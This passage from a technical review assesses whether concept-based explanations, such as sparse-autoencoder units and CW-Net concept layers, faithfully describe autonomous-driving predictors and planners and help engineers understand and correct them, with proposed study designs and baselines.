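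This result is partly reassuring for concepts in driving models. A circuit test replaces everything outside the circuit, whereas steering a single unit leaves most activations intact, so it should distort the rest of the model less. But changing one unit can also have too little effect. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that several "car ahead" units carry partly the same information. If so, ablating one may change nothing even though ablating the whole group removes the response to the car. An experimenter should therefore ablate similar units both separately and together, and repeat the test with at least two replacement values. If one replacement value for "car ahead" shortens the predicted path and another lengthens it, neither result can confirm the name.

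## Whether concepts help people understand and anticipate the model

A concept can pass every test against the model and still mean nothing to the person reading it. To find out whether it helps, researchers need to give participants a task and compare those who have the concept with those who don't.

### What a study can measure

Suppose an engineer watches a recording of a car approaching an intersection, and a screen lists the predictor's most active concepts, such as "pedestrian crossing" and "car ahead". A study could measure at least five outcomes:

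- whether she can predict the model's output, which researchers call simulatability;
- whether she notices when that output is wrong;
- whether she relies on the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong (calibrated reliance);
- how long she takes;
- how clear or helpful she finds the explanation.

A study of reliance has to include wrong predictions, because an explanation can make people accept every prediction, right or wrong. If participants accept 95% of the correct predictions and 80% of the wrong ones, the difference is only 15 percentage points. If an explanation lowers these shares to 85% and 30%, the difference grows to 55 points, although participants accept fewer predictions overall. An explanation that takes ten extra seconds to read can be practical for an engineer at a desk but not for a safety driver.

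Ratings of clarity are easy to collect, but they mainly measure plausibility, so they can't separate a useful explanation from a persuasive one. Suppose a pedestrian is at a crosswalk, and a model predicts that an approaching car will wait there because the car has been slowing down. People would probably rate an explanation that cites the pedestrian above one that cites the slowing, since a driver would give the pedestrian as the reason. But anyone who believed that explanation would wrongly expect the model to predict that a car slowing down at an empty crosswalk will drive on.

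### What human studies of other models found

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured how well people predict image classifiers, in experiments with 1,150 participants. The explanations were attribution maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the classifier. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Some participants saw maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, because a map that merely encoded the answer would have earned a perfect score. The usefulness of a method after $K$ study pictures is

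$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy of participants who studied with explanations}}{\text{accuracy of participants who studied without them}}$$

One group saw maps that highlighted visually striking regions and had nothing to do with the classifier. This group controls for the possibility that any extra picture makes people pay more attention. Averaged over the three rounds, participants predicted the classifier this often:

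| Task | No explanation | Uninformative maps | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% |

The maps helped people discover that the husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow. In the fox task, none of the six methods helped. Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps show where the classifier looks but not what it detects there, which matters when two classes look alike in those places. Concepts could show what it detects, but the experiments didn't include any. In an earlier study that Colin and colleagues summarise, neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped people find the features that biased a model.

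They also compared usefulness with a standard faithfulness metric that, like comprehensiveness, relies on removing the highlighted inputs. The relation was weak and possibly negative. This result is for attribution maps and may not carry over to SAE units, but it is a good reason not to assume that a faithful concept will help people.

Concepts did better in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025). With its concepts, people correctly predicted a text model's output in 98.3% of cases on one dataset and 86.7% on another, compared with 83.3% and 78.3% with an older method's concepts. However, participants inferred the output from an explanation they were shown, so part of the gain may come from concepts that revealed the answer.

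Some researchers replace the human participants with language models. In *ConSim* (2025), Poché and colleagues developed such a test for concepts, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a trained model in a similar role. To support this choice, the second paper cites earlier findings that scores obtained this way correlate with people's judgements of how useful explanations are.

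Some of the same researchers were later more sceptical. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models the task and the class names, but no examples or explanations. On several datasets, the language models still matched the tested model's answers more than 70% of the time, although half of those answers were wrong. The language models apparently solved the task themselves and made similar mistakes. When the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 1", an "explanation" that just named the predicted class worked best, because it revealed what each label stood for.

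A "left turn" concept has the same problem. A participant can infer from it that the model will probably predict a left turn, but not why. Any test of driving concepts should therefore include a baseline that shows only the name of the predicted manoeuvre. Replacing human participants may not save much money, since Colin and colleagues paid about $50 to test one method on one task.

### CW-Net on a real car

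The most direct evidence for driving comes from Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. They started with a planner that scores 146 candidate trajectories by how closely each one resembles human driving. Its last layer turns one activation vector per candidate into a score. Their method, CW-Net, replaces this layer with two parts:

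1. A concept classifier turns the vector into scores for 8 or 10 concepts, depending on the version. Examples are "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" (within 3 m) and "close to cyclist".
2. A new scoring layer receives only these concept scores and computes the candidate's final score.

Kenny and colleagues trained the classifier on labelled scenes, so the concepts have names from the start, unlike SAE units. They trained the scoring layer on the original planner's choices and left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, the driving metrics changed by less than 1%.

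They then tested CW-Net on a real car, on a closed course or a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat behind the wheel, and a dashboard showed the concept scores as percentages. They describe three events:

| Event | What the driver first thought | What the concepts showed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stopped just before a pick-up and drop-off zone | It stopped for the zone | "Close to another vehicle" was high | The driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles; the score fell and the car drove on |
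| The car stopped beside a traffic cone | It stopped for the cone | "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although there was no vehicle | The team removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place with a similar score |
| The car stopped for a cyclist in every test | It could be trusted to stop for cyclists | "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% | The driver began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds |

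A later analysis of the cyclist tests showed that the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit them. A rule-based backup system had stopped the car. The concept gave the driver a reason to be careful, but a simulatability test would have missed this benefit, because a driver who always predicted "the car will stop" would have been right every time.

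Removing the cone was a good test of the driver's first idea and ruled it out. But Kenny and colleagues didn't count the driver's correct predictions with and without the concepts, so their claim that the explanations help drivers predict the car rests on these three stories.

### The online study of CW-Net

To check the result with more people, Kenny and colleagues recruited 120 US residents online and showed them videos of the three events. The experimental group also read CW-Net's explanation, while the control group read that the car had learned to drive from human experts. Both groups then saw the driver's first, incorrect explanation and rated their agreement with it from 1 to 7.

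The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations (standard deviation 1.63) and 5.46 without them (standard deviation 0.89), a difference of 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). By event, $d$ was 1.39 for the cyclist, 1.04 for the cone and 0.83 for the parked vehicles. These effects are large, but ratings varied more in the group that saw explanations, so some of those participants probably kept believing the driver.

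Participants in this study did not have to predict what the car would do. The control group's sentence also named no specific cause for the stop, so the driver's idea was the only one they had. CW-Net's explanation gave people an alternative cause, which might lower agreement with the driver whether or not it is true.

A fourth event, which Kenny and colleagues left out of the main results, suggests that this happened. The car had braked for no visible reason, and the explanation given was "approaching stopped vehicle". Further analysis showed that the car braked because the part of the planner that generates the candidates had failed. The incorrect explanation still lowered participants' agreement with the driver by a statistically significant amount. They may have been right to doubt the driver's idea, but they did so for a false reason.

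### Can concept scores carry more than their names?

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the scoring layer bases its decision only on the concept scores. However, this doesn't guarantee that the scores mean what their names imply. Each score is a number with many decimal places, and the network can learn during training to encode other information in those decimals, a problem known as leakage.

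Suppose two candidates in the same scene score 0.81 and 0.84 for "close to another vehicle". The parked vehicles are equally close in both cases, but the second candidate brakes harder, and the scoring layer has learned to rank the candidate with the higher number first. A driver would read both scores as "there is a vehicle nearby", but the decision depends on the 0.03 difference, which encodes braking.

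CW-Net probably relies on such differences. The version with 8 concepts has three for steering (left, right, straight), two for speed (slow, stopped) and three that can each be true or false. That allows $3 \times 2 \times 2^3 = 48$ combinations, too few to tell 146 candidates apart. Fewer still should be available within a scene, because some concepts, such as "at an intersection", should be the same for every candidate. Yet the new scoring layer reached a "ranker accuracy" of 0.94, which seems to be the share of cases in which it picked the same trajectory as the original planner. Some of the extra information may be harmless, for example if a higher score means the classifier is more certain.

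The classifier's errors also suggest that the scoring layer uses information other than what the concepts' names describe. The classifier's average F1 was 0.31, and only 10% of the scenes it labelled "close to another vehicle" had a vehicle within 3 m, yet the scoring layer still copied the planner well. Kenny and colleagues reply that a poorly recognised concept is useful because it shows what the planner failed to learn. This was true of the cyclist, but the classifier also tended to predict "close to another vehicle" in general, so a high score for that concept explains little by itself.

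The faithfulness argument doesn't apply to the event with the parked vehicles. The car was using a variant in which the original planner drove and the classifier ran alongside it only as a probe, so the concepts had no effect on the decision.

An experimenter can test for leakage in two simple ways. The first is to round every concept score to yes or no and count how often the planner still picks the same trajectory. The second is to lower the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" while the car is braking beside the cone and see whether the car drives on. Kenny and colleagues changed the scene but do not report changing the scores directly.

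A simpler scoring layer makes the reasoning easier to follow. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (Karuppasamy, Gangisetty et al., 2025) uses a sparse linear layer to predict a driver's next manoeuvre from 17 annotated explanations, so a person can add up each explanation's contribution. But a simpler layer doesn't prevent leakage. The most common explanation, "a left turn coming ahead", comes close to naming the manoeuvre it is supposed to explain.

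### Ratings of intentions and motion concepts

The study closest to trajectory prediction collected only opinions. In *Towards trustworthy multi-modal motion prediction* (2023), Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues worked with DenseTNT, which predicts 12 paths without probabilities. They grouped the paths' endpoints by lane into intentions, such as "follow the lane" and "change lane", and gave each intention a probability. In a survey, 39 technical experts compared pictures of the original paths with pictures of the intentions.

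The experts rated the intentions 4.10 out of 5 for interpretability and the paths 3.21. When they had to choose, 34 of the 39 (87.2%) found the intentions easier to understand, while the other five found them more confusing. Many said they would rather know the general behaviour than the exact path.

But the two displays differed in more than the grouping. Only the intentions came with probabilities, which some participants mentioned as an advantage. The grouping also discards endpoints that are off the road or in oncoming traffic. Almost 7% of DenseTNT's predictions went against the direction of traffic, so the clearer display hides some of the model's worst mistakes. An engineer who relies on it will overlook these errors, which is a problem if the planner receives the original paths rather than only the cleaned-up intentions.

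The same survey shows how much ratings depend on presentation. For another predictor, PGP, experts rated several paths above a single path (4.18 against 3.41). For DenseTNT, the difference was small and not statistically significant (3.59 against 3.28), which respondents attributed to the missing probabilities.

*TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) explains models that recognise actions in videos or answer questions about them. Its name refers to "trajectory-aware concepts", but these trajectories are the paths of moving points in the picture, and TraCE doesn't explain trajectory forecasts. Fifty participants rated how well a concept for motion matched the four clips that activated it most. TraCE's concepts received 4.22 out of 5, compared with 2.52 for concepts based on body poses and 2.27 for concepts described in words.

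Lee and colleagues also repeated the ratings with a randomly chosen concept next to the same clips:

| Type of concept | Correct concept | Random concept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion paths (TraCE) | 4.22 | 2.67 | 1.55 |
| Body poses | 2.52 | 2.55 | −0.03 |
| Words | 2.27 | 1.86 | 0.41 |

Participants could tell a correct TraCE concept from a random one, but not a correct pose from a random pose. Without the random comparison, the poses' score of 2.52 would have looked like a modest success. The concepts' score of 4.22 shows only that they fit their top clips, because participants didn't predict any of the model's answers.

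### A study with three groups

The random concepts in TraCE suggest a way to test whether concepts help people anticipate a trajectory predictor. Participants see a traffic scene from above with one car marked and choose which of four paths is the model's top-1 trajectory. The paths end several metres apart, so a choice can't be wrong by only a few centimetres. In half of the scenes, the top-1 trajectory differs from what the driver did, so someone who knows traffic but nothing about the model would be right only about half the time.

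The experimenter assigns each participant to one of three groups:

- no concepts;
- the concepts that are most active in this scene;
- the same number of concepts, taken from another scene.

The other scene should have a similar road and similar road users. Otherwise, participants would notice that a concept such as "pedestrian crossing" is wrong because their scene has no pedestrian. The experimenter should choose at random among the scenes that meet these conditions. If the experimenter always picked scenes with a different prediction, participants could use the wrong concepts to rule out an answer. The lists should also omit manoeuvre names such as "left turn", which give away the path.

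Here are invented accuracies for three sets of concepts:

| | No concepts | True concepts | Concepts from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 50% | 64% | 50% |
| Set B | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Set C | 50% | 58% | 38% |

Set A helps because of the information its concepts give about the scene. Set B helps only as much as any other list of concepts would, perhaps because reading a list makes people look at the scene for longer. Set C contains real information, but people also follow it when it is wrong. A study with only the first two groups couldn't tell B from C, since the true concepts raise accuracy by 8 points for both sets.

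If $N$, $T$ and $S$ are the accuracies with no concepts, true concepts and swapped concepts, the gain splits into two parts:

$$T - N = (T - S) + (S - N)$$

The difference $T - S$ is the effect of having the right concepts instead of the wrong ones, and $S - N$ is the effect of seeing a list that doesn't reliably describe the scene. For set C, these differences are 20 and −12 points, which add up to the gain of 8. Reporting only the 20 would exaggerate the benefit, because part of it comes from the harm done by the wrong concepts.

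Participants should also rate their confidence and the clarity of the concepts. Suppose both groups that see set C rate its clarity 5.6 out of 7, despite a 20-point difference in accuracy. This result would be expected if the explanation persuades people whether or not it is correct.

The study doesn't have to be large. If each participant judges 30 scenes, chance alone gives individual accuracies a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and differences in skill might raise this to 12. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups then requires about 90 people per group, and a 10-point difference requires about 23. As in the earlier tests, the scenes should come from different logs.

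People can see the concepts during the test, so a gain doesn't prove that they learned how the model works. To check whether they did, the experimenter can reveal the model's choice after each scene and end with a block in which nobody sees concepts, as Colin and colleagues did with their maps.

### Developers, safety assessors and passengers

One study can't show whether concepts help every kind of user. Colin and colleagues point out that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. In the survey by Carrasco Limeros and colleagues, some participants said that a developer may want more information even if it makes the display more complicated.

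A developer wants to know why the model failed and has hours to find out. A study could plant a fault in a predictor, for example by training it to ignore cyclists, and measure how many developers find the cause and how fast. The list of concepts may be long and specific, and it may make the model look bad. Whether developers can then improve the model is a separate question.

A safety assessor has to decide whether the model is fit for use, so missed errors are more serious than slow answers. The study should include many wrong predictions and report missed errors and false alarms separately. An average over ordinary scenes would give little information about the rare cases that matter to the assessor. Faithfulness matters most here, because a plausible explanation that hides an error could lead the assessor to approve an unsafe model.

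A passenger has only a few seconds and can make little use of more than one or two concepts. Kenny and colleagues suggest that explanations could help passengers when a car drives very cautiously or gets stuck. A suitable test would be to stop a video just before the car acts and ask participants what the car will do next. Members of the public can take this test online, but their results wouldn't show whether the same concepts help developers. Safety drivers also have only seconds but must be ready to take over, so a study of them should measure how often and how early they intervene.

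## Whether concepts help engineers correct the model

A developer who knows why a planner fails still has to make it drive better. Editing concepts could be a quick way to do this, because changing a unit's value takes far less work than collecting new data and retraining. But engineers can improve a model in many other ways, so a better score after an edit doesn't show that they needed the concepts.

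### The best simple alternative

A fair test asks whether a correction that uses concepts beats the best simple method that doesn't, on data that nobody used to choose either of them. If $Q$ is the driving quality on such data, the value of the concepts is

$$V = Q(\text{concept correction}) - \max_b \, Q(b)$$

Here $b$ stands for each simple alternative in turn, including leaving the model unchanged. The sign is reversed for an error such as minADE, where lower is better. The right alternatives depend on the fault. If a planner drives too fast, an engineer could give less weight to progress, penalise fast candidates or retrain the last layer on a few hundred examples. Each alternative should get as much tuning as the concept correction.

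The test needs three sets of logs: one for finding the concepts, one for tuning the strength of the edit and the alternatives, and one for the final scores. Without this separation, an engineer can mistake chance for improvement. If an engineer tries 50 edits that have no real effect, and chance alone shifts each score by about 0.01, the best edit will look about 0.02 better, but this gain will disappear on new logs.

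### Three ablated units in GTRS

Motzkus and Bernhard corrected the planner GTRS by setting three units of its 256-unit SAE to zero in every scene. They chose unit 177 because it had a negative influence on several scoring heads. They added units 59 and 71 because these correlate closely with unit 177 and also influence several heads. The scores come from the benchmark's evaluation of the selected trajectories, not from the planner's own estimates:

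| Measure | SAE inserted | Three units ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.4963 | 0.5926 | +0.0963 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.7457 | 0.8754 | +0.1298 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.8943 | 0.9645 | +0.0702 |
| Keeping enough time to a collision | 0.9004 | 0.9667 | +0.0663 |
| Avoiding collisions that would be its own fault | 0.9179 | 0.9722 | +0.0543 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.9987 | 0.9989 | +0.0002 |
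| Ego progress | 0.6378 | 0.5378 | −0.1000 |

If each scene is scored as either a pass or a fail, the planner left the drivable area in about 12% of scenes instead of 25%. But progress fell by 16%, and Motzkus and Bernhard describe the new behaviour as more conservative.

Part of the 0.096 gain only makes up for damage done by the SAE itself. The unmodified planner scores 0.524, so the improvement over it is 0.069. The improvement is 0.041 over the larger SAE, which reached 0.552 without any ablation or interpretation of its units. The 0.552 is the best of twelve results, however, so it may be partly due to luck.

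Motzkus and Bernhard report scores on the NAVSIM benchmark's evaluation data, but they don't say which data they used to choose the units. Using the same data for both would be less harmful here than in the example with 50 edits, because their analysis used the planner's predicted scores, not EPDMS. It would matter more if they had tried several groups of units and kept the best, since 256 units allow about 2.8 million possible groups of three.

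They also report no control with random units ablated. This matters because the planner's score changes considerably even between SAEs with similar reconstructions. An experimenter could draw 200 groups of three correlated units, matched to the original group in how much zeroing them changes the activations, and ablate each group. If 30 of these ablations raised EPDMS by 0.096 or more, the circuit analysis would have contributed little to the result.

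The strongest simple baseline is probably changing how the planner combines its scores. An engineer could lower the weight of the progress score, tuning it on separate logs. Each weight gives a different balance between progress and safety, so the ablation improves on reweighting only if it achieves better safety at the same level of progress.

### A speed vector for slower traffic

Taş and Wagner used a concept to adapt the predictor RedMotion to traffic that is slower than its training data. They created the slower traffic artificially. For each road user in the Waymo validation data, they took the first half of the recorded future path and stretched it over the full eight seconds, which halves the speed. Then they added their SAE-based speed vector to the activations at three strengths:

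| Strength $\tau$ | minADE | Final error of the closest path (minFDE) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 3.271 m | 4.617 m | 0.580 |
| −30 | 1.685 m | 2.870 m | 0.224 |
| −50 | 1.174 m | 1.798 m | 0.236 |
| −70 | 1.808 m | 2.035 m | 0.302 |

At a strength of −50, the vector reduces minADE by 64%. Taş and Wagner chose this strength using their earlier measurements of how the vector changes predicted speeds. A strength of −50 lowers them by roughly 50%, which matches the shift they had created. In real traffic, an engineer would have to estimate the shift first. The results for −30 and −70 are encouraging because even these poorly matched strengths cut the error by almost half.

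The vector's only competitor in this experiment was the uncorrected model. An obvious alternative is to shorten the predicted paths directly, by taking the first half of each one and stretching it in the same way as the recorded paths. If $\mu_{m,t}$ is the original prediction for mode $m$ and $r_t$ the original recording, the error of this method is approximately

$$\min_m \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \mu_{m,t/2} - r_{t/2} \rVert_2 \;\approx\; \min_m \frac{2}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T/2} \lVert \mu_{m,t} - r_t \rVert_2$$

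The right-hand side is the model's ordinary minADE over the first four seconds, on unaltered data. Errors usually grow with time, so this should be lower than the model's normal error over eight seconds. Shortening the paths would therefore undo the shift almost perfectly, without access to the activations. Taş and Wagner don't give the four-second error, so we can't tell whether it is below 1.174 m. They also don't test the speed vector from plain PCA in this experiment, although it gave nearly as linear control as the SAE version.

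The altered data favours both methods because only the future motion is slowed, so a car that has been driving at 10 m/s suddenly continues at 5 m/s. If drivers in another city were really more cautious, their past motion would be slower too, and the predictor could adapt to some of the difference without help.

A speed vector is more likely to be useful when traffic is faster than expected. To double the speed of an eight-second prediction by stretching its path, an engineer would need 16 seconds of path, but the model predicts only eight. A speed vector lets the model find a longer route that fits the lanes. It also adds little computing time, raising the total for eight road users from 50.2 to 51.1 milliseconds. But it works only if the model responds to it. On Argoverse 2, the speed vector couldn't slow predictions by more than 3%, whereas shortening the paths directly would still work.

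### A scoring adapter and its controls

The Purdue planner often generates a good candidate but selects a worse one. Gagvani and colleagues trained a small network, called an adapter, to correct the scores while the planner itself stayed frozen. For each of the 50 candidates, the adapter receives three inputs: the SAE's unit values for the scene, the candidate's path and its original score $\hat{s}$. It estimates the scoring error $\hat{r}$, and the planner then selects the candidate with the lowest corrected score

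$$\tilde{s} = \hat{s} + \hat{r}$$

This experiment comes closest to passing the test, because Gagvani and colleagues also trained two versions of the adapter without the SAE's units. One receives the raw activations. The other has an encoder of the same size as the SAE's, but this encoder starts from random weights and learns only to correct the scores. The planner's average error before correction was 1.40 m, so the percentages can be converted into centimetres:

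| Input to the adapter | Average rank of the selected candidate (1 is best) | Reduction in error | In centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 16.7 | – | – |
| Raw activations | 16.2 | 2.74% | 3.8 |
| Encoder trained from random weights | 16.1 | 2.86% | 4.0 |
| SAE units | 15.6 | 3.44% | 4.8 |

The raw activations recover 80% of the gain, and the encoder trained from random weights recovers 83%. The SAE adds 0.58 percentage points over the better control, or about 8 mm. Its contribution looks larger when measured by rank. The better control improves the rank by 0.6 places and the SAE version improves it by 1.1, so almost half of the SAE version's improvement depends on the SAE.

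Even this remainder may have other causes. Gagvani and colleagues used the same validation data to decide when each adapter's error was low enough to stop training and to report the results. All three versions share this advantage, but it makes a difference of 8 mm harder to trust. The experimenter should also resample whole recordings to estimate the margin of error, and repeat the training with several random seeds.

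The versions also differ in ways other than their use of concepts. The SAE centres the activations and scales them to a fixed length before encoding them, while the adapter with raw activations skips this step. The SAE had also trained for 100 epochs on 415,663 scenes beforehand, while the random encoder trained only during the adapter's eight epochs. Testing an ordinary autoencoder with the same scaling and prior training, but without sparsity, would separate the effect of sparsity from the effects of these other differences.

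SAE units can't contain more information about a scene than the activations they come from, a limit that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out for language models in *Position*. So if the SAE does help, it probably makes the information easier for a small network to use. This could be valuable in practice, but it wouldn't show that the units are named correctly, because the adapter mixes all 384 of them and would work equally well if every name were wrong.

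In one published example, the corrected planner stays at a red light where the original would have accelerated into the intersection. A correction like this matters much more than one would guess from the 4.8 cm average. It would be useful to know whether the two control versions also stay there.

### Gains without faithfulness, and faithfulness without gains

Suppose a planner gives a fast candidate trajectory a score of 0.80 and a slow one 0.75, but their true quality is 0.40 and 0.70. The planner selects the fast one, so any edit that lowers its score by more than 0.05 relative to the slow one improves the driving. An engineer may ablate a unit believing that it represents "empty road" when it responds to dry asphalt. The driving still improves if the ablation lowers the fast trajectory's relative score by more than 0.05.

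Something similar may have happened in GTRS. Motzkus and Bernhard regarded unit 177 as suspicious because it lowers several scores, but a planner needs units that lower the scores of bad candidates. The higher EPDMS after the ablation shows that the planner drives better on this benchmark without the three units. It can't confirm an explanation of them, because Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what the units represent when describing the ablation.

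A successful edit is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's own concepts, because SAEs with random parts can do about as well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which some parts kept their random starting values or had to stay close to them. In one version, for example, every unit had a random direction that training could not change. On a test of targeted edits to a language model, these SAEs scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72. Their units were also nearly as interpretable, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs.

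Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The TopK type, which both driving studies use, recovered 43%. These figures may not carry over to the Purdue planner, whose SAE has no more units than activations. But the frozen version would be an easy control for the planner's adapter. If units with random directions also reduced the error by 3.44%, the learned concepts could not be the reason for the improvement.

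Conversely, a correct explanation may bring no improvement when the model has little to gain from it. In GTRS, "car ahead" unit 58 influences the traffic-light score, which may be a shortcut. But the planner with the SAE already scores 0.9987 for traffic-light compliance on this benchmark, so removing the shortcut could add at most 0.0013. Ablating unit 58 everywhere could also make the planner worse at avoiding the leading car, because the unit affects other scores too. An engineer could instead cut only the unit's link to the traffic-light head.

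Editing the activations can't fix some other faults. The real car that failed to recognise cyclists lacked suitable inputs for them, so no change to its "close to cyclist" concept could have given the planner their positions. An SAE placed just before the scoring step can't help when all the candidates are bad. In such cases, a faithful explanation can still help engineers see that they need to add a sensor or improve the part that generates candidates, but the gain will come from those changes.

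### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

All three experiments measure the model's output without letting the model drive for any length of time. In an open-loop test, the model makes a prediction or plan from a recorded situation, and the next situation comes from the recording regardless of the model's output. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle follows the plan, and its new position and speed become part of the next input.

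Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give different results for the same planner. For example, a planner that makes a new plan every half second might drift 2 cm to the left each time. An open-loop test puts the car back on the human driver's path before every plan, so the error never exceeds 2 cm. In a closed-loop test, the car is 40 cm off after ten seconds unless the planner corrects for the drift. An open-loop score therefore can't distinguish a planner that recovers from one that drifts into the next lane.

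Gagvani and colleagues say their evaluation is entirely open-loop. Motzkus and Bernhard describe NAVSIM as an open-loop benchmark too, yet they present their ablation as a way to improve closed-loop behaviour. NAVSIM compares a plan with the human driver's path and also checks it for collisions and rule violations. An extended version comes closer to a closed loop by generating possible next steps of a scene, but it doesn't show how the ablated planner behaves over a whole journey.

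The loss of progress makes this gap important. In the recordings, the vehicle approaches each situation at the speed the human driver chose. A more cautious planner would arrive more slowly, and its low speed would be part of the input. If the planner has learned that slow vehicles usually stay slow, it may slow down further and finally stop in an intersection. The lower speed could also give the planner more time to react and make the benefit larger than on the benchmark.

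Closing the loop for a predictor means connecting it to a planner. If a speed vector makes the predictor forecast slower traffic, the planner may pull out in front of an approaching car. The other driver then has to brake, which makes the forecast look accurate even though it caused the braking. This effect can't be detected by computing minADE on recorded data.

A closed-loop comparison should test the unmodified model, the concept correction and the best simple alternative from the same starting situations, in traffic that reacts to the car. It should report collisions, completed journeys and travel time separately, so that avoiding collisions by standing still doesn't count as a good result.

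### Known faults and unknown ones

Researchers have compared SAEs with simple methods far more thoroughly in language models, and the early results were mostly negative. *AxBench* (2025) tested whether methods can detect 500 given concepts in text and steer a model to write about them. Asking the model to include the concept and fine-tuning it both steered the model better than raising an SAE unit's activation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that received SAE units did not consistently beat strong classifiers without them.

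Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests of a kind not seen in training, and the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, argues for judging interpretability by its results on measurable tasks tied to a concrete safety goal. His examples include Anthropic work in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

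Later work is more favorable to SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAEs come close to the fine-tuning method LoRA on the *AxBench* tasks if a supervised procedure selects and labels the units. The earlier results may therefore have been weak partly because of which units were chosen. But this procedure needs labels, and SAEs are attractive for motion data mainly because they work without them.

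Peng and colleagues explain the mixed record by what people use the methods for. Simple methods work better when people already know the concept they want to detect or change. SAEs are more promising for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as a property of headlines that predicts how many people click on them.

Driving models can't be asked for a concept in words, so prompting, the strongest competing method in language models, is unavailable. The distinction between known and unknown concepts still fits the driving experiments well. Speed is a known concept with a simple formula, and an engineer who wants slower predictions can slow them down directly. But in GTRS, nobody knew in advance that removing unit 177 and two related units would keep the planner on the road more often. The SAE may be most useful there for finding the fault, which engineers can then fix with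 whatever method works best.

The alternatives to an SAE are different for finding faults than for fixing them. Without an SAE, an engineer could sort the test scenes by drivable-area score and look at the worst hundred. To be worth using, the SAE would have to help engineers find more real faults in the same number of hours, or faults that those scenes don't show.

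## Comparing methods across model architectures

An engineer who wants to use concepts to find faults may have to choose a model as well as a method, and people often confuse the two questions this raises. An experimenter can test which method explains a given model better by keeping the model fixed and changing the method, for example by comparing how faithfully an SAE and a set of linear probes describe Wayformer. Testing which model is easier to explain, for example Wayformer or GTRS, requires applying the same method to both.

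If an SAE scores 0.90 on Wayformer and a set of probes scores 0.70 on GTRS, the gap could come from the methods or from the models. The best method can also depend on the model. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that in the language model Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs were clearly better than other types at isolating an unwanted concept so that it could be removed, but they had no such advantage in the smaller Pythia-160M. They suspect that the smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

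The models being compared should also have similar prediction errors. A predictor that always forecasts a straight path at constant speed is very easy to explain, but it is too inaccurate for most uses.

### Why the published scores answer neither question

The three SAE studies on driving models differ in nearly everything that could affect a score:

| | Wayformer | GTRS | Purdue planner |
|---|---|---|---|
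| Position of the SAE | Flattened scene embedding, shared by all modes | One vector per candidate, just before scoring | Single query vector after the last block |
| Numbers to reconstruct | 12,288 | About 256 | 384 |
| SAE units | 49,152 | 256 | 384 |
| Active at once | 128 | 64 | 24 |
| Share of units active | 0.3% | 25% | 6% |
| Data | nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo Open Motion and Shifts | NAVSIM | WOD-E2E |
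| Output | Paths of one road user, with probabilities | Scores for candidate plans | 50 candidate plans with scores |
| A main result | The SAE shifts predictions by 0.263 m | The SAE lowers the driving score from 0.524 to 0.497 | An adapter with SAE units lowers the error by 3.44% |

The results in the last row are in metres, points of driving quality and percent of an error, and these units cannot be converted into one another.

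Even "sparser" is ambiguous here. The GTRS SAE can use one active unit for every four numbers it reconstructs and the Wayformer SAE one for every 96, so the GTRS SAE seems to have the easier task. But GTRS has a separate vector for each candidate, so an engineer who wants to know why the planner preferred one candidate to another has to read up to 128 unit values, as many as for a whole Wayformer scene.

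Taş and Wagner came closer to a fair comparison. They used the same labels for RedMotion, Wayformer and HPTR, and all three models had a hidden dimension of 128. But they read Wayformer's activations before its attention layers, which mix the predicted road user's motion with the rest of the scene. RedMotion's first attention layers process only the predicted road user's motion, so they could read its activations after those layers.

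The similar probe accuracies therefore don't show that the three architectures are equally easy to explain. Taş and Wagner also measured how widely the activations spread over their dimensions. The result was close to the value they consider ideal, $1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.09$, for RedMotion and HPTR, but lower for Wayformer. They attribute this to the difference between encoders with and without attention, so it reflects which part of each model they measured as much as the models themselves.

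The layer a vector is taken from matters even within one model. RedMotion's speed vector gave less linear control when it came from the first motion module, so an experimenter who tested only that module might have concluded that RedMotion is hard to control.

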